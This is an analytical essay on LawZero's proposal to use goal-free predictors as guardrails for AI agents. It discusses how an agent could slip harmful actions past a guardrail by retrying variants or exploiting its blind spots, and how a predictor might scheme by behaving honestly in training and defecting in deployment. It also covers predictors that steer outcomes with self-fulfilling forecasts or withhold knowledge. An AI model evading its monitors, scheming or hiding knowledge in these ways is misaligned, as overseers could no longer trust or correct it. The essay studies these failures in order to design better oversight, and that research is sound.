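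Wiblin raised the old objection that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent, and Bengio named over-optimisation as the main danger. If developers train a policy separately from its guardrail, and the policy is much smarter than the guardrail, it may find proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Bengio called the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He offered two defences for an agent built from a predictor.

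The predictor could also estimate how far each of its answers can be trusted. Suppose it gives a 0.97 probability that a proposed action is safe, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.99. A scaffold that required the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.95 would reject the action. This should help when the predictor gives wide intervals for unusual questions, but not when it gives a narrow interval around a wrong answer. Bengio said that his guarantee does not formally depend on these intervals. It comes from a training objective that penalises departures from the Bayesian answer, together with random noise during training.

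The other defence is to train the policy and the guardrail together. Developers who control both can stop the policy from optimising hard in areas where the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. They could not do this if the guardrail only vetoed the actions of another company's agent, because they would not control how that agent searches. This restriction may make the agent less capable, because a policy limited to areas of confident prediction will miss good but unfamiliar ideas. Bengio expects better reasoning to make the agent at least as capable as current ones, but no such agent exists yet to test.

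Formal guarantees are possible for an agent that optimises, at least under ideal conditions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor whenever it is uncertain enough that optimising seems risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor approaches zero over time. It also proves that the optimising part will not cause any given event with a short enough description until a mentor has caused it. If deleting a database were such an event, the optimising part would not do it until a mentor had. But the agent reasons with a universal prior that no computer can evaluate exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. The guarantees also depend on mentors, so they do not establish Bengio's claim about an agent built from a predictor.

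### One network in both roles

The scaffold that turns the predictor into an agent restores the ability to act and the preference between outcomes, both of which Fornasiere and colleagues want to limit. Bengio does not see this as crossing a sharp line. He told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail already makes an agentic choice when it accepts or rejects something, though its only goal is to avoid danger. The new agent also pursues the user's goal, and an underestimate of harm can help it do that.

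When one network both chooses the actions and checks them, the check also loses the independence of a separate guardrail. In the same interview, Wiblin said that even a less intelligent Scientist AI would be useful as a monitor because it would be an independent judge, built very differently from the agent. Bengio completely agreed. A network that does not know how easily neighbours can recognise the one resident in a row of the table may choose to publish it and then approve its own choice. A separate guardrail might not have the same gap in its knowledge, but a separate agent might learn to exploit the gaps that the guardrail does have. Joint training removes that adversary but leaves the choice and the check with the same gaps, so fixed limits on what the agent's account can do would still be worth having.

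The two plans also differ in cost. Bengio accepted Wiblin's rough estimate that training an equally capable monitor alongside an agent would double the computing bill, although he thinks a guardrail specialised in predicting harm could require less computing. An agent built from the predictor would need only one model, but that model would have to be as large as the best commercial systems, and LawZero cannot afford to train one that size on its own. Wiblin reports that some critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter.

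Zhao and colleagues could measure a predictor's effect by running the same agent with and without it. That test wouldn't work for an agent built from the predictor, because the scaffold couldn't choose an action without the predictor. Researchers would instead have to compare the new agent with a different one, such as a commercial agent trained by reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and with the same permissions.

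## Can a predictor really be without goals?

Using a predictor to veto an agent's actions and building an agent from its predictions both require a predictor whose answers don't serve goals of its own. LawZero hopes to get one through training that doesn't reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Critics have three main reasons to doubt that this will work. Training for accuracy might produce a part of the network that plans toward its own goals. When people act on forecasts, the forecast that scores best might be one that helps cause the outcome it predicts. And a predictor might contain information that never appears in its answers.

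### A planner inside the predictor

An *inner optimiser* is a part of a trained network that searches for ways to achieve something, although nobody designed it to. For example, a network that learns to predict chess games will predict better if it can work out which moves win, so training may well build a search for winning moves into it. The worry is that such a search could come to choose the predictor's own answers.

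*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a set of working notes on LessWrong, argues that the best predictors will probably be *consequentialists*, systems that pursue their objective by any available route, including manipulating people or hacking the computer they run on. If the objective is to predict what a camera will record, the most accurate system would seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever. Training on old recordings doesn't reward this, because nothing the system does can change them. But the notes argue that a very capable predictor must already make thousands of small decisions a second about what to attend to and which calculation to run next, and training has tuned all of them to improve its predictions. If it later becomes able to take over more computers, it would naturally generalise by using that ability for prediction too. The author calls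 this a default assumption and is not confident that it will happen.

A commenter objected that people fit predictors to past data. If part of the network makes today's prediction slightly worse so that later ones will be easier, training weakens that part because it adds error, and with a fixed dataset no later gain offsets the loss. The author replied that a clever enough optimiser would predict honestly during training and wait until deployment to do otherwise. The commenter answered that a predictor that crashed on deployment, or displayed a picture of a paperclip, would also get a perfect training score, so the author still had to explain why training would produce a scheming optimiser in particular. Training improves a network in small steps, so before it produced a perfect schemer it would have to produce clumsy ones that sometimes mistook training for deployment, and further training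 would correct them.

This is a good objection to the idea that a schemer would develop gradually, but it is weaker if the parts already exist. A predictor of human affairs has to represent people who plan and deceive, and training rewards it for representing them accurately. To scheme, it would then need only a connection between the machinery it uses to represent them and its own answers, and nobody knows how large a change that would take.

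LawZero replies, as in its safety case, that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss, however their bad answers arise. An inner optimiser would still need a long, coordinated series of underestimates to cause the harms that Bengio and colleagues consider. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* illustrates this rarity with the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio uses the negative logarithm of this probability as a measure of agency. Here it is about 664 bits, the amount of information needed to pick out a winning way of playing.

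Programs that win at Go exist because people trained them to win. Rarity is therefore reassuring only if training doesn't favour the rare predictors. They must also be rare among accurate predictors, since nobody would deploy inaccurate ones. The LessWrong notes in effect claim that planners are common among very accurate predictors, which would make the theorem's R_shell large. The commenter in effect claims that training would not favour planners, which would keep C_bad small. LawZero needs the product of the two to be small, so showing only that training does not favour planners would not be enough.

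An appendix to the safety case breaks the estimate down further. Within a loss band, the share of dangerous predictors at any stage of training is at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − d × Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous ones become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that would lead to the harm. K_μ measures how strongly the random starting networks favour those patterns, and K measures how strongly training favours them by accident.

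The limit on the share depends heavily on Ψ, as some invented values show. If d is a million and Ψ is 0.001, their product is 1,000. If the other three terms add up to 350, the share is at most e^−650, which is effectively zero. But if Ψ is 0.0003, the product is only 300 and the limit becomes e^50, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues derive Ψ for an idealised band shaped like a sphere and otherwise assume that it is large enough. An inner optimiser is an obvious way for that assumption to fail, because a single mechanism could produce all the harmful errors together.

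The reply also depends on harmful errors noticeably raising the training loss, which is averaged over many questions. If dangerous errors affect one question in a million and each adds 2 units of loss, the average rises by only 0.000002, so a deceptive predictor falls in practically the same loss band as an honest one. LawZero requires training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, which helps as long as those questions resemble the ones the predictor will get from the gate.

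A different defence is to compare several predictors. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the announcement of a paper on learning by imitation, proposes asking for help whenever plausible models disagree about a probability. If one model has a hidden aim and another is honest, they will disagree as soon as the hidden aim affects an answer, and a person can then decide. This works only if an honest model is among the plausible ones. The announcement claims that the scheme limits what inner optimisers could accomplish, but not that eliminating them in practice would be easy.

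Aims can also come from the people a predictor describes. *Formal inner alignment prospectus* imagines a Dr Nefarious who wants to influence others through their models of him. If a predictor correctly predicts what he will do, he has some control over the prediction, because he decides what he will do. Bengio and colleagues reply that recognising a malicious agent should raise the predictor's estimates of harm. This reply is convincing for a gate that queries the predictor with one fixed question. To get a low estimate of harm from an accurate predictor, Dr Nefarious would have to be unlikely to do harm. He would have far more room to influence people if the predictor wrote out his plans in full.

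### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor with no inner optimiser could still steer events if its designers rewarded it for predicting them correctly. For example, inflation forecasts affect what people buy, and so affect inflation. A forecast that affects what it predicts is called a *performative prediction*, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performative prediction among the fundamental problems with oracles.

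Suppose a bank's customers watch a published forecast of the probability of a run (a rush to withdraw deposits). If the forecast is below 0.3, customers stay calm and the true probability is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or more, many panic and the true probability is 0.98. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.98 are then both honest, because publishing either one makes it accurate. Researchers call such forecasts *fixed points*.

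Suppose the designers score the predictor with the *log score*, a standard measure of accuracy. The predictor's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats, and lower is better. If it honestly forecasts a yes-or-no event with probability p, its expected loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

- At 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats.
- At 0.98, it is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 3.91 ≈ 0.10 nats.

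A predictor that minimises its loss will therefore publish 0.98 and bring on the run. Its forecasts are never false, and its loss function includes nothing specific to banks. If calm customers made a run only 1 percent likely, the expected loss on the calm forecast would be about 0.06 nats, and the same predictor would keep the bank open, because the score rewards making the world predictable.

The log score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. This result assumes that the forecaster has no influence on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper stated this assumption explicitly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that without it proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs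 a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not honest. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they design rules that bring the best forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

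A predictor trained only on old records never collects this reward, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways in which steering could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Habits learned from historical data might generalise badly once the model can influence outcomes. Developers might use a training method that does not rely on gradients. Economic competition might also select for steering, and LawZero would find this hard to prevent by itself. It can refuse to choose among its own predictors by their record after deployment, but customers will probably look at that record when choosing between companies.

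### When a warning has no honest answer

The bank example has two honest forecasts, but some cases have none. Suppose a gate holds back the table of illnesses by village whenever the forecast probability that readers will identify someone is 0.5 or more. The true probability is 0.8 if the table is released and 0.2 if it isn't, because local gossip could still identify someone. No forecast can then be honest, because any forecast of 0.5 or more blocks the table and makes the true probability 0.2, while any lower forecast releases it and makes the true probability 0.8.

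A predictor that minimised its log loss would answer 0.5, which is wrong by 30 percentage points. That answer happens to block the table here, but Hudson gives a hospital example with a worse outcome. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, so these patients get no extra care and most of them die.

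The simplest solution is to ask a conditional question. The gate can query the predictor for the probability of identification if the table is released, and the answer is 0.8 whatever the gate then does. The hospital can ask about the risk with and without extra care and let its doctors choose.

This works for a predictor without goals, but a predictor that seeks a high score can exploit conditional questions too, because its designers can check a forecast only for the action that someone takes. Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions and wants a particular outcome. Action A produces it with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.69 nats. If it claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker picks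 B, so the lie about A is never tested. The expected loss falls to 0.56 nats because the result of B is easier to predict. A guardrail with this incentive might exaggerate the danger of any action whose results are hard to predict.

Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the best action. Hudson avoids this problem by making two or more predictors compete. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards B, because B is equally easy for both to predict and the gains cancel. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the decision-maker uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. If one predictor falsely reports 0.2 for A and the other honestly reports 0.5, the decision-maker picks A,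 and the dishonest predictor loses about 0.22 nats on average. Hudson proves that honest reporting is then an *equilibrium*, in which neither predictor can do better by changing its answers, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action.

The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. If they have the same gap in their knowledge, competition won't reveal it. The conditional questions are also essential. If a regulator instead published the average of two competing forecasts about the bank, one predictor could report 0.98 while the other reported 0.05. The average would be 0.515, the customers would panic, and the predictor that had caused the run would win easily.

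### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take the reward away from any answer that people read. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random device occasionally erases the forecast before anyone can read it.
3. After an erasure, the designers wait to see what happens and score the erased forecast against it.
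4. If there was no erasure, people read and use the forecast, but it earns no score.

The oracle's best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram where arrows mark what influences what. No arrow leads from the world in which people read the answer to the oracle's score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

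A warning from such an oracle can prevent what it predicts. If the table would be published without a forecast, the oracle gives a probability of 0.8, the gate blocks publication, and the probability falls to 0.2. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-defeating forecast.

But the forecast still has effects, even though the oracle has no incentive to seek them. If the probability of a bank run with no forecast were 0.35, the oracle would answer 0.35, which is high enough to set off the panic. A commenter on the LessWrong notes also pointed out that people who receive a blank answer know it and may behave unusually, so the oracle would be predicting a strange situation. The oracle must also optimise only the current answer, or it could use the answers that people do read to make later questions easier.

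Erasures are also a problem for a gate, which must either refuse or allow the action when the forecast is missing. If it refuses, the designers don't learn what the action would have done. If it allows the action, and 1 percent of forecasts are erased, 100 out of every 10,000 actions go ahead unchecked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by limiting erasures to the world model that the system uses for planning. No real action then goes unchecked, but the result depends on the model being right about what would have happened.

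### Choosing between two honest forecasts

LawZero also relies on a model but asks about every possible forecast, not just a missing one. In its design, publishing a forecast is an *intervention*, an event imposed on the model from outside, like a doctor giving a drug. For each value q, the scaffold can query how likely an event would be if the system published q. Fornasiere and colleagues put such questions to the predictor during training but say that getting accurate answers is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the training data include small artificial situations in which forecasts alter outcomes.

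In symbols, let Q̃ be the published forecast and let do(Q̃ = q) mean that the system publishes q. A forecast about y in context x is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

For the bank, the scaffold would find that 0.05 and 0.98 both satisfy this equation. The predictor's job ends once it has accurately reported what effect each forecast would have, and it receives no training signal from the choice between them.

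The scaffold still has to choose an answer, and even a rule with no goal can determine what happens to the bank. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. Under that rule the scaffold would pick 0.05, because it is closer to an even chance than 0.98 is. But if calm customers made a run only 1 percent likely, the choice would be between 0.01 and 0.98, and the scaffold would pick 0.98 and ruin the bank.

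By July, Bengio and colleagues were allowing the scaffold to choose the answer with the lower predicted probability of the designated harm. This puts a goal back into the system, but auditors can read it in the code, and a single choice between two numbers gives it little power. The goal would have more power if the scaffold made thousands of linked choices, or chose among whole paragraphs of text, because the scaffold could then find combinations no auditor had considered.

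If the designers listed bank runs as a harm, the guardrail would withhold the 0.98 forecast anyway, because publishing it makes a run far more likely than publishing no forecast. If they didn't, the preference for less harm may not favor either forecast, and another rule is needed to choose between them.

When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the one that comes closest. With forecasts in whole percentages, the closest in Hudson's hospital is 70 percent, which leaves the patients without extra care and misses the true 90 percent by 20 points. A forecast of 71 percent would bring extra care but miss by 51 points. The guardrail might not block the 70 percent forecast, even with death on its list, because if patients get no extra care when there is no forecast, publishing 70 percent is no worse than abstaining. The designers could add a safety criterion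 too, but asking about the risk with and without treatment would be much better.

### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A predictor could also fail to be honest even if it influenced nothing during training. Suppose the network has computed that neighbours will recognise the one resident in a row of the village table. It might still answer 0.05 because a human reviewer who missed the row would have given that answer. If people understood every training example correctly, truthful answers and the answers a person would give both fit the examples perfectly. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned, which is called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

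LawZero's separation of facts from claims gives the predictor a way to learn the difference between what is true and what people would say. Its design also includes an *Explainer*, a model that proposes statements relevant to a question. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, which feeds into the final answer. For the village table, the statements might be that the row counts a single person (0.99) and that, if so, neighbours know that person's age (0.95). If recognition has a probability of 0.9 when both are true, its overall probability is at least 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85. To return 0.05, the predictor would have to understate at least one of these three numbers, which an auditor could question, or give inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

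Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem. The network might encode beliefs that it cannot express in words, which would never appear in an explanation. They also accept that an inner optimiser might produce generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. In that case they rely on coordinated errors being rare, so the defence against hidden knowledge depends partly on the same unproven assumptions as the defence against inner optimisers.

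Bengio makes a more limited claim in his talk. His predictor classifies statements as "true", "false" or "unknown". At worst, he says, it will answer "unknown" when it could have given the answer, but people can trust its confident answers. A gate can therefore refuse any action that the predictor does not confidently classify as safe. Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so the predictor would instead classify the statement that the probability of harm, given the data, is below a limit. That statement is either true or false, even though the harm itself is uncertain.

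This is a sensible way to use a predictor that may withhold knowledge, because silence leads to a refusal. However, the gate may refuse many harmless actions. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and it depends on words keeping their meaning inside the network. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of an unobserved statement might drift. He has arguments that it should not, but could not completely rule it out. If "causes harm" came to mean "causes harm that somebody reports", the predictor could be confident and consistent and still approve the village table.

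### What tests could show

Steering is probably the easiest of these failures to test for. Researchers could build many small simulations like the bank, each with two consistent forecasts, and vary which outcome is easier to predict. A predictor that kept forecasting the more predictable outcome would be steering, even if its designers didn't intend it to. Researchers could also ask it what would happen after each possible forecast, then run the simulation to check whether it correctly predicts the effects of its own forecasts.

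Hudson has run experiments of this kind in a simple artificial environment. Models trained to compete did not learn to steer, even where the environment rewarded steering. In models that had already learned to steer, competition removed the behavior faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did. This suggests a risk in LawZero's short-term plan to adapt existing language models. If such a model has already learned to influence its readers, training that only stops rewarding this behavior may not fully remove it.

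To test for hidden knowledge, researchers could give a predictor records that together imply a fact that no single record states and most people would miss. They could then ask whether the fact is true and, separately, whether an expert would say it is. If the predictor used the fact in other forecasts but answered that it was false when asked directly, it would be withholding knowledge. This test works only for facts the researchers know, while the gate will also depend on facts nobody has checked.

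Inner optimisers are harder to rule out, because a capable one would behave normally in tests. Even if researchers could recognise every dangerous predictor, training 300 independently and finding none dangerous would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are. They would have to train about three million to show by sampling alone that fewer than one in a million are dangerous.

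## Is the predictor right about the actions an agent chooses?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor without goals can still be wrong. How much harm its mistakes cause depends on which actions it has to judge. Harmful actions are usually rare, so most of the actions it flags as harmful are safe. And because the agent chooses which actions to propose, the predictor may be wrong about them more often than it is about randomly chosen test actions.

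### Rare harms and the choice of threshold

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are harmful. The predictor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 2 percent of the harmless ones, and the gate blocks every flagged action. The gate stops 9 harmful actions, misses 1, and blocks about 200 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 209 blocked actions, about 4 percent, are harmful.

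Most of this predictor's alarms are false because harmful actions are rare. A harmful action is 45 times as likely as a harmless one to set off an alarm (0.90 / 0.02), but the odds of harm start at 1 to 999, so an alarm raises them only to 45 to 999, a probability of 4.3 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this predictor classifies 98 percent of actions correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 percent correctly. Zhao and colleagues found that real predictors can also be fairly accurate overall yet miss many risky actions, particularly when predicting several steps ahead.

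A rule that blocks an action only when harm is more likely than not would release all 209 flagged actions in this example, including the 9 harmful ones, because each flagged action has only a 4.3 percent chance of being harmful. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, a risky action with a predicted risk of 0.45 got through because the threshold was 0.7.

A better threshold depends on costs. Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if the harm happens, and B the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

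p > B / (B + L)

If the chance of harm is 4.3 percent, the gate should block the action when the harm would be more than about 22 times as bad as a needless refusal. A leaked medical record is surely that much worse than a report that goes out an hour late. If the harm would be a misspelt heading, the gate should let the action through.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm, but each extra catch tends to cost more. These invented figures are for the same predictor and the same 10,000 actions:

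| Threshold | Recall | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Middle | 90% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Low | 99% | 9.9 | 999 | 1% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 3 more harmful actions and blocks 190 more harmless ones, or about 63 for each harm prevented. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks nearly 900 more harmless actions for each additional harm prevented. The middle threshold suits an operator who would accept blocking 100 harmless actions to prevent one harm. The low threshold may be justified if the harm would kill people.

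A second check could remove many of the false alarms. Suppose another predictor with the same error rates checks the 209 flagged actions, and the gate blocks only those that both predictors flag. It would then block about 8 harmful actions and 4 harmless ones, so two thirds of the blocked actions would be harmful. It would miss about 2 harmful actions instead of 1. These figures hold only if the two predictors make their mistakes independently.

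Recall is also hard to measure when harmful actions are rare. If a test contains only 10 harmful actions and the predictor catches 9, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 56 percent to over 99 percent.

### How choosing favours underestimated risks

A recall of 90 percent means that one harmful action in ten gets past the predictor. If an agent keeps proposing harmful variants until one passes, and the predictor's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is

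1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If a predictor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and each try is independent, an agent that tries 22 harmful variants has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through. Some systems already limit the number of tries. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guardrail explains each refusal to the agent and allows at most three proposals before the agent has to move on from that screen state. Three tries would still give a harmful variant a 27 percent chance of passing, and each new state would allow three more. To keep the chance at 10 percent over five tries, the predictor would need to catch about 98 percent of harmful actions.

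The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because variants of one plan are similar. If the predictor identifies why the first variant is harmful, it may well catch all the others. If every variant got the same verdict, the chance of a harmful plan getting through would stay at 10 percent. For five tries, the chance is therefore probably between 10 and 41 percent. The calculation doesn't apply to most revisions, which are honest attempts to fix a problem.

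An agent with good intentions can still choose a plan whose risk the predictor has underestimated, simply because it compares options. Suppose an agent has many possible plans, each with a true 5 percent chance of causing harm. The predictor's estimates are too high as often as too low, and are typically off by a factor of about two in the odds. (In the calculation below, the errors in log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7.) The agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

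| Plans compared | Typical lowest estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

With a threshold of 1 percent, the gate would usually block a plan picked at random but would often pass the best of a hundred. Statisticians call this the *optimiser's curse*. The option that looks best among many tends to be one whose estimate was too favourable. This happens here even though the predictor has no bias and the agent isn't trying to fool it. A more capable agent may compare more plans, which makes the problem worse.

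An agent that looks for the most useful plan the gate allows has a similar problem whenever useful plans are also risky. The gate blocks most of the risky plans but allows those whose risk it underestimates, and these are the most useful plans left.

A perfect Bayesian predictor would avoid this if it had all the information the agent used to choose. Of the actions it gave a 1 percent chance of harm, 1 percent would turn out harmful on average, however the agent chose among them. In the example, it would treat the spread in its estimates as noise and return 5 percent for every plan. A real predictor only approximates the Bayesian answer, and a search can find actions whose risk it underestimates. The agent may also have information the predictor lacks. If only the agent has read a list of residents' ages, its choice of table can depend on facts that the forecast leaves out.

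### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

The main formal answer is in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio and co-authors. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts of harm and the right member is in the minority, the average can be far too low. If it adopts the highest forecast instead, the true probability of harm can't be higher. In practice some theories fit the data much better than others, so Bengio and co-authors use the most pessimistic theory's forecast only if that theory still has enough weight.

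Write T for a theory, P(T | D) for its posterior weight given the data D, and h(T) for the probability of harm that it implies for a proposed action. The true theory is T\*. The first result covers independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from the same unchanging process. The gate picks the theory T̂ with the largest product P(T | D) × h(T). After enough observations,

h(T\*) ≤ h(T̂)

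With enough observations, the true theory has more weight than any other. The chosen theory therefore has no more weight than the true theory, but its product of weight and h is at least as large, so its h must be at least as large too. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

Data from an agent are rarely independent, because what it does next depends on what it has already seen. For dependent data, the gate ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers accept. If α is less than δ × P(T\*), where P(T\*) is the weight the true theory had before any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

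h(T\*) ≤ the largest h(T) among the theories kept

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely to lose too much of its weight. Bengio and co-authors compare the inverse of that weight to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a price has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, so the true theory has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its original weight.

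With probability 1 − δ, this bound holds for all actions and at all times simultaneously, so it addresses the optimiser's curse. When it holds, and if the gate has calculated it exactly, an agent could compare a million plans without finding one whose true risk exceeds the bound.

### A case with three theories

Suppose the predictor has three theories about who reads the table of illnesses by village:

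| Theory | Weight | Chance that someone identifies the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone reads it | 0.70 | 1% |
| A local journalist reads it | 0.25 | 5% |
| Neighbours search it for people they know | 0.05 | 60% |

The average is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 5 percent. A gate with a 10 percent threshold would allow the table's publication, even though the table has a 60 percent chance of exposing a patient if the third theory is true.

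Under the rule for independent data, the three products are 0.007, 0.0125 and 0.03. The third is the largest, so the gate uses 60 percent and blocks the table.

Under the rule for dependent data, the result depends on α. The second theory has 26 percent (0.25 / 0.95) of the combined weight of itself and the theory ranked above it. The third has 5 percent by the same measure. With α at 0.1, the gate drops the third theory, uses 5 percent and publishes. With α at 0.04, it keeps the third theory, uses 60 percent and blocks.

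If each of the three theories started with a weight of 1/3, the guarantee holds with probability of about 70 percent when α is 0.1 and about 88 percent when α is 0.04. For 99 percent, α would have to be below 0.0033, and a theory with well under 1 percent of the weight could then block the report by itself.

### What the pessimism costs

Bengio and co-authors tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. The agent learned about the list from its winnings and favoured the arms that seemed to pay best. If any payout exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. High rewards were therefore linked to harm, as they might be for a company whose most profitable options are also dangerous. There were only 1,024 possible lists, so the researchers could calculate the posterior exactly.

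The experiment ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting and compared the two pessimistic rules with a gate that averaged over the theories and one that was told the hidden list. With α close to 0, the rule for dependent data rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than simple averaging. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions didn't hold in this game, was about as cautious as the other rule at a low α.

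The experiment supports the theorem but casts doubt on its usefulness. At the settings that left the agent able to act, pessimism had no consistent advantage over averaging. The theorem also requires an α below 0.00005 for a 95 percent guarantee, because each list began with a weight of 1/1,024.

Averages mislead in another measurement too. At larger values of α, the bound covered the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50 percent, the bound was usually too low.

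Even the gate with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1. Its predictions were right for every action, but a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

When a gate refuses an action, the task can continue if a mentor takes over. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* hands over to a mentor when it is unsure, and it is wary of novel schemes because it allows for a huge loss that it has never experienced. A gate that is unsure about most actions would need a lot of the mentor's time.

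### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds require the true theory to have some weight from the start, and they guarantee nothing if it doesn't. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on a forum, argues that this condition is circular. To check it, someone would have to show that one of the predictor's theories is accurate about everything relevant to harm, which is close to the safety problem the bounds were meant to solve.

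In an example from the 2024 paper, a coin is fair, but the predictor gives weight to only two theories, say, that heads comes up 70 percent of the time or that it comes up 30 percent of the time. No matter how many times the coin is tossed, the predictor keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

Designers can reduce this danger by including a very wide range of theories, but each theory then starts with less weight, so α has to be smaller. A smaller α lets more of the pessimistic theories survive, so the gate blocks more. "Circular" is perhaps too strong a word, since a theory could be adequate for judging reports without being right about the whole world. But nobody has shown how to check that a theory is adequate for an agent that does many kinds of work.

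The pessimistic rule has an advantage when theories disagree about what counts as harm. In one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and in another, that someone has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two, and an average might follow the wrong one. With a small enough α, the gate very probably keeps both and uses the higher estimate. It could then block an action that would hurt a villager who never complains.

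In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that more computing power will tighten these bounds. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to search for the pessimistic theory quickly enough and how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The theorem rules out such loopholes only for an exact calculation, which no computer could do for real reports, emails and payments.

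### A guardrail as capable as the agent

Bengio's group requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. The case for this is strong if the agent might be hiding something. A predictor that can't follow a plan can't estimate the plan's effects, and a capable agent can consider many more plans, including more that the predictor misjudges. But checking is sometimes much easier than planning. For example, it takes little intelligence to notice that a payment is going to the wrong account, however clever the reasoning behind it.

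LawZero will probably not meet its own condition at first. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* describes meeting it as the ultimate goal, and the condition gets harder to meet whenever a company releases a better agent.

A predictor can be as capable as the agent and still have less information. An agent that has worked on a project for a month has information about it that isn't in the predictor's context. A guardrail as capable as the agent can also make the same mistakes as the agent.

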